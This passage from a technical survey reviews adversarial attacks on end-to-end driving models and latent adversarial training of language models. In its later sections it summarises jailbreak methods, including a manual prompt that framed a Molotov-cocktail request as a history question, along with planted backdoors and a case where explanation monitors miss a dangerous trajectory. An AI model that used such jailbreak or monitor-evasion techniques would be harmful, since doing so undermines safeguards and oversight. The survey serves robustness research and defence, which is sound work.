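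*RobustE2E* connected ST-P3 to CARLA and added universal noise, computed in advance on nuScenes with a limit of 0.2, to the model's camera images. Over two routes in three kinds of weather, the average driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5, and route completion fell from 100% to 65%. In the same paper, image noise from a single FGSM step also sent a robot car off course.

*RobustE2E* concludes from these tests that complete driving systems amplify a model's weaknesses. But the robot car ran a much simpler model than UniAD or ST-P3, so its failure under FGSM cannot show that the rest of the system worsened the attack's effect. A fair test would measure the same model under the same noise, both on recordings and on the road.

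There is also evidence that the rest of the system can compensate for a model's errors. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues placed printed patches in CARLA and left the driving agents' code unmodified. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. A patch of random noise, tried on one of them, had no effect. Patches designed to change the steering made the model predict a wrong direction, but the car stayed in its lane.

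Two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, have a rule that overrides the model when its planned path points too far from the next GPS target. When Wong and colleagues disabled this rule in TCP, the steering attack succeeded. In NEAT it still failed, probably because the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands smoothed out the error. Wong and colleagues also calculated that TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible at at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The experiment covered only two places on the map, but it shows that a planned route several metres off does not always take the car several metres off. The tests on UniAD included no such safeguard.

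A drive can also be dangerous when the car barely deviates from the centre of its lane. When Sahu and colleagues blurred every fourth camera frame, the driving score of the agent Transfuser fell from 100 to 18. The car completed its route and averaged 0.13 metres from the lane centre, compared with 0.23 metres without an attack. It lost its points through collisions and traffic violations.

Sahu and colleagues also used bounded image noise that makes detectors report objects that aren't there. With the noise limited to 8 on every frame, Transfuser's score fell to 5.4, and the score of another agent, Interfuser, fell from 74.2 to 50. They credit Interfuser's safety controller for its higher score under attack, but the controller also made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack. These results come from a single route, so the figures are rough.

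A single summary score can also hide the type of failure. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked SimLingo, a driving model built on a language model, on ten simulated routes. They perturbed the images once every ten frames:

| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes on which the car got stuck |
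|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PGD | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 70% |
| Colour changes | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Adversarial flow matching | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% |

Changing the image's colours reduced route completion the most, but it did so by keeping the car stationary at the start, which is much safer than leaving the road. Zeng and colleagues' method, which uses a trained network to generate a whole altered image, made the car leave the road most often. Each altered image took almost seven seconds to compute, so this version could not be run live in a moving car.

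*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) put UniAD through a different kind of closed-loop test, in which the attackers controlled surrounding vehicles and left UniAD's images and features alone. Both UniAD and VAD scored above 0.8 out of 1 in normal traffic and clearly worse when nearby vehicles behaved aggressively. Good performance in normal traffic is therefore weak evidence of how either model will behave in a dangerous situation, even without adversarial noise.

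### Later work and vision-language-action models

No independent team appears to have repeated the module-wise attack since 2024. The three sets of joint-attack results on UniAD (Wang and colleagues, *RobustE2E*, and Zhang and colleagues) come from overlapping groups of researchers. Zeng and colleagues mention the attack but call its need for full access to the model impractical.

Much of the newer work concerns vision-language-action models, which take images and text instructions and output movements for a robot or car. The features that the image encoder passes to the language model are an obvious place to add noise, but the published attacks do not add it there. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) comes close. Its attacker can read these features and uses gradients through the image encoder to find image noise that shifts them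 as far as possible, but cannot change them directly and has no access to the language model.

*When Alignment Fails* (2025) optimises an image perturbation and a text perturbation against one objective, as a joint attack does. Both perturbations enter at the start of the model instead of at successive stages.

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which output a trajectory and a readable intermediate explanation, such as a note to slow down for the car ahead. The attackers left the images unchanged and corrupted the text input with scrambled words, odd capital letters and typing errors. In closed-loop simulation, this pushed the car significantly further from its reference path in 72% of 50 scenarios for the first Alpamayo model and 48% for its successor. The attackers drew one random corruption at each step and used no gradients.

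The written explanations also changed, but these changes correlated only weakly with changes in the trajectory. Sometimes the explanation was wrong but the car drove normally, and sometimes the trajectory shifted a long way while the explanation barely changed. A monitor that checks only the explanations could therefore miss a dangerous route, as could one that checks only UniAD's forecasts when the noise targets the planning loss.

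## Training models against noise at several stages

Developers can also use a joint attack to make a model more robust. For each batch of training data, they run the attack on the current model, leave the noise in place and update the parameters to lower the loss. With a noise term at every stage, the min-max problem from the background section becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_k\| \le \epsilon_k \text{ for all } k} \; \sum_j w_j L_j(\theta, x, \delta_0, \dots, \delta_{n-1}, y)\Big],$$

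where $L_j$ is a stage loss and $w_j$ its weight.

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per batch. An attack with five iterations adds five of each, so training takes about six times as much computation. The interface noise adds little computation.

The worst joint attack does at least as much damage as the worst input-only attack, so training against joint attacks lowers an upper limit on the damage from input-only attacks, but that limit can be well above the actual damage. Suppose model A has a worst-case loss of 1.0 under input-only attacks and 5.0 under joint attacks, while model B has losses of 1.5 and 2.0. Joint training favours B, although A is better protected against an attacker who can tamper only with the cameras. Experiments are needed to determine whether interface noise helps against real inputs.

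### Noise inside image classifiers

The first experiments treated the layers of a single classifier as the stages. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018) mainly wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary images. They saved each layer's gradients from one batch and added the scaled signs of those gradients to the same layer during the next batch, which required no extra passes.

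The noise still lowered accuracy even though the saved gradients came from other images. On a small network without robust training, adding noise of strength 0.1 at all layers reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7%, while FGSM on the image reduced it to 41.6%. The saved gradients had almost no effect when the noise was added only to the image.

As a training method, layerwise noise improved accuracy on clean images but gave less protection than image noise against strong attacks. These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10:

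| Noise during training | Clean images | FGSM, strength 0.02 | FGSM, strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 67.5% | 34.7% |
| On the image | 88.7% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| At the layers, from the previous batch | 91.2% | 88.0% | 68.4% |

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, computed the noise from the current batch instead. Their objective subtracts a penalty on the size of the noise from the loss, as Wang and colleagues' attack later did. The noise $r_m$ at layer $m$ starts at zero and follows the rule

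$$r_m \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, r_m + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\,\frac{g_m}{\|g_m\|},$$

where $g_m$ is the gradient at that layer and $k$ the number of steps. The penalty appears as the factor $1-\eta$, which shrinks the old noise before each step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and steps of length 1 in a constant direction, the noise grows to 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and can never exceed 10. Here the penalty does limit the noise, whereas in a sign step it hardly matters. Liu and colleagues also updated the model at each of the $k$ steps instead of waiting for the attack to finish.

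They then varied which layers received noise in VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers. Robustness was highest with noise in the first four layers and fell when they added noise to deeper ones. They say the reason is unclear. Their theoretical argument cannot establish it because it derives only an upper bound on how far noise at each layer can move the output, and the actual effects may be far below that bound. They also used the same amount of noise at every layer, which may have been too large for the deep layers, since features have no natural scale. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa had found that accuracy on clean images kept improving as they extended the noise to deeper layers, so the best choice of layers also seems to depend on whether the goal is robustness or accuracy on clean images.

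Noise in the early layers worked better as a supplement to PGD training on the image than as a replacement for it. On CIFAR-10, the network that Liu and colleagues trained with layer noise was 91.7% accurate on clean images and 28.9% under PGD, while a PGD-trained network scored 83.1% and 41.4%. Layer noise did better against Carlini and Wagner's attack, scoring 48.1% compared with 42.4% for PGD training. Using both methods raised accuracy under PGD to 44.3% but caused the usual drop in clean accuracy, to 82.0%.

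Park and Lee wanted to reduce the compute needed for robust training. Training with one-step FGSM is fast but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its robustness partway through training. A single step finds good noise only if the loss is nearly linear around the input, and FGSM training can destroy this near-linearity. Park and Lee's method uses one backward pass to compute the gradients at the image and two inner layers, takes a sign step at all three, and trains on the result. To first order, this adds the attacker's gain from small noise (the weighted sum of the gradients' l1 norms, as described above) to the ordinary training loss, so training directly reduces that gain. It also makes the loss flatter, which keeps the single step accurate.

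Park and Lee tested the trained models on three image datasets, using AutoAttack and 50-step PGD from ten starting points. Models trained with their method were more robust than those trained with most other fast methods, including *You Only Propagate Once*, and about as robust as those trained with full PGD. Training took about as long as with FGSM. In this case the latent noise improved robustness to noise on the image, the only kind of attack tested.

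### Robust training for UniAD and VAD

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to complete driving models. They fine-tuned a trained UniAD for three epochs (passes through the training data), with five attack iterations per batch and noise at five places. Each epoch took a day on eight data-centre GPUs. Under l-infinity PGD, planning error fell from 2.43 metres to 2.11 after one epoch, 2.07 after two and 1.72 after three. Two more days of training lowered it only to 1.68.

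The method also adjusts the weights of the stage losses every 100 batches. It first divides each stage's latest loss by its previous value to obtain a ratio $R_j$. A stage whose loss falls slowly has a high ratio and should gain weight:

$$\gamma_j = \exp\!\Big(\frac{R_j - \bar R}{\sigma_R}\Big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{N\gamma_j}{\sum_k \gamma_k}, \qquad w_j \leftarrow 0.2\, w_j + 0.8\, \alpha_j.$$

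Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios, and $N$ is the number of stages. Suppose all weights start at 1, the tracking and planning losses have not changed, the motion and occupancy losses have fallen by 5%, and the mapping loss has fallen by 10%. The new weights are about 1.74 for tracking and planning, 0.61 for motion and occupancy, and 0.31 for mapping. Falls of 0.5% and 1% instead of 5% and 10% would produce the same weights, because dividing by $\sigma_R$ removes the overall scale of the differences.

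Zhang and colleagues report weights that are much closer together, at 1.023 for planning, 1.009 for tracking and 0.981 for mapping. The formula would normally produce larger gaps, so their software may have used a rule that separates the weights less. Their step-by-step algorithm also inverts the ratio, which would give more weight to the losses that fall fastest. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check which version Zhang and colleagues ran.

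They compared their method with four kinds of training that put noise only on the images. These are UniAD's planning errors in metres:

| Attack on the images | No robust training | FGSM training | PGD training, l1 | PGD training, l2 | PGD training, l-infinity | Module-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.47 | 1.62 |
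| MI-FGSM | 2.47 | 2.06 | 2.44 | 2.28 | 2.13 | 1.70 |
| PGD, l1 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| PGD, l2 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 1.69 | 1.63 | 1.52 |
| PGD, l-infinity | 2.43 | 1.99 | 2.28 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15 | 2.68 | 2.48 | 2.31 | 1.78 |

Module-wise training gave the lowest error under every attack except FGSM, and it harmed clean performance less than the other methods. Planning error without an attack still rose by 0.20 metres, or 19%. The training barely helped against l1 and l2 noise, but those attacks had little effect even without it.

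All four simpler methods did better than module-wise training under FGSM, which contradicts the paper's statement that its method consistently outperforms the others. However, these results probably reflect a weak attack more than a better defence. An attack should increase the planning error, but three of the four methods had a smaller error under FGSM than on clean images. The multi-step version, MI-FGSM, raised the same models' errors above two metres.

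The results for VAD are harder to interpret. Its planning error under l-infinity PGD fell only from 0.93 to 0.89 metres, while its clean error rose from 0.73 to 1.08. The 1.08 figure may be a mistake, because the trained VAD's error was only 0.72 to 0.73 metres under two of the three black-box attacks. If it is correct, the training made VAD worse in ordinary use and gave it almost no protection. Zhang and colleagues also report overall reductions of 0.64 metres for UniAD and 0.58 metres for VAD, but neither matches any row of their results. The largest reduction listed for VAD is 0.11 metres.

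Training helped more against joint attacks. It reduced UniAD's error under the planning-loss attack by 58%, but the remaining error was still about 2.5 metres. It lowered VAD's error under the summed-loss attack by 0.54 metres.

#### Which part of the training helped

Leaving out one noise term at a time during training gives some idea of what each contributes. With all the terms included, UniAD's error under PGD was 1.72 metres. It rose to 2.17 without image noise, 2.13 without noise on the car's own intention, and 2.11 without noise on the agent features. Omitting the noise on the map features or the predicted states of road users raised the error less, to 1.98 and 1.93 respectively.

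In a separate set of runs, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent features were the most important place to add noise, both when they trained with only one noise term and when they left out just one. They report repeating each setting 20 times. At three days per training run, 11 settings would occupy an eight-GPU machine for 660 days, so the repeats may have involved shorter runs.

Module-wise training used an image budget of 0.8, four times the budget of the test attacks. When Zhang and colleagues halved it to 0.4 and kept the interface noise, the error rose to 2.08 metres, slightly worse than the 2.00 from ordinary PGD training. If the simpler methods trained with a budget of 0.2, some of module-wise training's advantage over them may come from stronger image noise. Training the PGD baseline with an image budget of 0.8 would test this.

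In another test, removing the adaptive weights raised the error from 1.23 to 1.31 metres. Neither number matches the 1.72 metres in the main results, although the stated attack and training settings are the same. The stage losses levelled off after about 6,000 batches with adaptive weights, compared with 8,000 without them. The weights therefore seem to speed up training but have only a small effect on robustness.

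Zhang and colleagues also froze one module at a time during the robust training. Freezing the tracker made little difference and sometimes helped, but freezing the planner made the result much worse. Apparently the later stages had to learn to tolerate bad inputs, but the tracker did not have to produce cleaner ones. A developer with limited computing power could try retraining only those later stages.

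#### Driving in simulation

The closed-loop test in CARLA applied precomputed universal noise to the images. The noise barely affected UniAD's driving score, which fell from 39.42 to 37.91 before robust training and was 38.86 afterwards. VAD's score fell from 37.72 to 25.64. Zhang and colleagues report VAD's score after robust training as 35.39 in their table but 26.87 in their text. The table's figure would mean that training recovered about 81% of the loss, compared with about 10% for the figure in the text. Success rates in the same table fit the higher score better. For instance, VAD completed 17.5% of overtaking manoeuvres without an attack, none under attack, and 16.7% under attack after training.

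UniAD's success rate for emergency braking was 14.54% without an attack, 7.27% under attack, and 27.41% under attack after robust training. The same 27.41% appears for obeying traffic signs, so one entry may be a copying error. The table has no scores for the trained models without an attack, so it's unclear whether robust training makes a car drive worse when it isn't under attack.

### Latent adversarial training of language models

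The layers of a language model act as stages in a pipeline, each passing a list of numbers to the next for every word or word fragment of the text. In latent adversarial training, developers perturb these numbers and train the model to behave correctly anyway. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) credits 2019 posts by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger for insights behind the approach. The word "relaxed" in Hubinger's title, "Relaxed adversarial training", means that the attacker's problem allows more solutions, because the attacker may choose internal states directly instead of having to find an input that causes them.

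Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal. For each harmful request they had a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The attacker looks for noise that minimises

$$-\log P(r) - \log\big(1 - P(c)\big),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the perturbed model assigns to a reply. If the harmful answer has a probability of 0.01 and the refusal 0.90, this loss is 6.9. If noise changes the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.30, the loss drops to 1.3. The developers then leave the noise in place and train the model with the two replies exchanged, so that it refuses despite the noise. They also train on harmless conversations without noise, to preserve its general abilities.

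The attack optimises noise at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate l2 limit at each layer. It perturbs only the activations for the request, not those for the reply. Sheshadri and colleagues report that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and they settled on four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. They tuned the noise limits in every experiment, so a larger total amount of noise is less likely to explain the advantage than it was for the joint attack on UniAD. For one method of removing dangerous knowledge, however, which trains the model at a particular layer, noise worked best immediately before that layer.

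The main test was resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests that it should refuse. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, from 2024:

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attack success, prompts rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
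| Attack success, attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Attack success, gradient-guided text search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Attack success, many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Relative computation for training | – | 1 | 9 |

The last column combines latent noise with noise on the word embeddings, the model's first layer of numbers, so latent noise alone may not explain all of the improvement. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding noise by itself on the older Llama-2-7B, and found that adding latent noise made the model more robust on average for about the same amount of computation. A rival method that trains on adversarial text needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model and did better on only one measure.

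The defence was incomplete. The researchers still got the Llama-3 model to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail with a manually written prompt that presented the request as a history question. They also found the method hard to tune, because the results depended on the data, the layers and the size of the noise.

Training with latent noise also helped remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger phrase activates. The developers did not know the triggers and had only a rough idea of the behaviour to remove. On one of five models, a safety score for replies to triggered prompts was −6.95 at first, −1.27 after ordinary training and 2.78 after training with latent noise. In tests on unlearning, where developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, repeated training on two examples recovered on average 74.7% of the lost performance without latent adversarial training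 and 59.9% with it.

A later method uses random noise instead of an optimised attack. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, collected 4,862 cases in which random noise at a single layer made a model give an unsafe answer. They then trained six models for 20 steps to give the original, safe answer while noise disturbed the same layer. Afterwards they blended the new parameters with the old ones, in proportions chosen to keep accuracy on a common-sense test within five percentage points of the original.

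| Model | Attack success at the worst layer, before | After | Arithmetic problems solved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% | 28% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% | 13% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 30% | 82% | 79% |

The gain varied widely, and the most vulnerable layer changed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was layer 17 before training and layer 14 afterwards, so protecting one layer may leave another vulnerable. The test also used the same kind of random noise as the training, and optimised noise is more dangerous. In an earlier experiment on that model, before this training, random noise at the most vulnerable layer succeeded on 41% of prompts, while noise from a single gradient step succeeded on 82%.

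### Is it worth training on impossible internal states?

Some of the noise in these experiments pushes a model into states that no real input could cause. A developer who cares only about attackers with access to the cameras or the prompt might think training against that noise is wasted effort.

Casper and colleagues argue that perturbing a model's internal states is useful because developers cannot search every possible input. A backdoor might respond only to one phrase among billions, but that phrase and the noise added to the internal states may activate the same mechanism. Training against the noise can then weaken the mechanism even if nobody finds the phrase. The researchers want to protect against failures that developers did not foresee, and they do not assume that an attacker can change the internal states.

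Their experiments mostly support the argument when noise is applied at a single well-chosen layer. They planted eight backdoors in an image classifier and then trained it on clean data with noise either on the image or at a late layer. They tested it on the backdoors and on 18 kinds of attack that the training had not included. To compare the methods, they trained models with many budgets and plotted robustness against clean accuracy. Latent noise gave the better trade-off on all the tests. It improved the combined measure by 68% more than image noise did for the unfamiliar attacks, and by the same amount for backdoors triggered by a patch in the image. For backdoors triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. Image noise made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks in most runs, so staying within realistic inputs doesn't guarantee safety either.

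The evidence from text was weaker. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, training with latent noise worked only about 1% better than training with embedding noise. On Llama-2, latent noise removed planted backdoors better than embedding noise with one training dataset and worse with another. In some settings, training with either kind of noise strengthened the backdoors. Casper and colleagues found latent training less predictable than input-based training and more sensitive to the choice of layer.

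Training on impossible states can also make a model too cautious. Suppose a driving model gives pedestrians a danger score of 0.90 and harmless shadows a score of 0.55, and brakes above 0.70. If training allows noise of up to 0.40 in this score, a pedestrian's score can fall to 0.50, so a model that must never miss a pedestrian has to brake at 0.50. It will then brake for every shadow, even without an attack. If no allowed change to the images could lower the pedestrian's score below 0.80, the old threshold was already safe and the extra braking is unnecessary.

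The language-model results show little of this effect, since the trained Llama-3 still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The driving results do not show whether it occurs, because planning error combines needless braking with other mistakes.

Developers can reduce the waste by keeping the noise closer to states that occur in practice. Casper and colleagues clipped every perturbed value to the range found in the current batch. They also tried scaling the noise to the normal variation of each feature, but saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues used a similar scaling in one unlearning experiment and also restricted which parameters could be trained. With both changes, the model forgot less of the unwanted material but kept more of its general ability. Neither clipping nor scaling ensures that a real input could produce the noise, and a limit strict enough to ensure this would remove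 the protection against unforeseen inputs that Casper and colleagues wanted.
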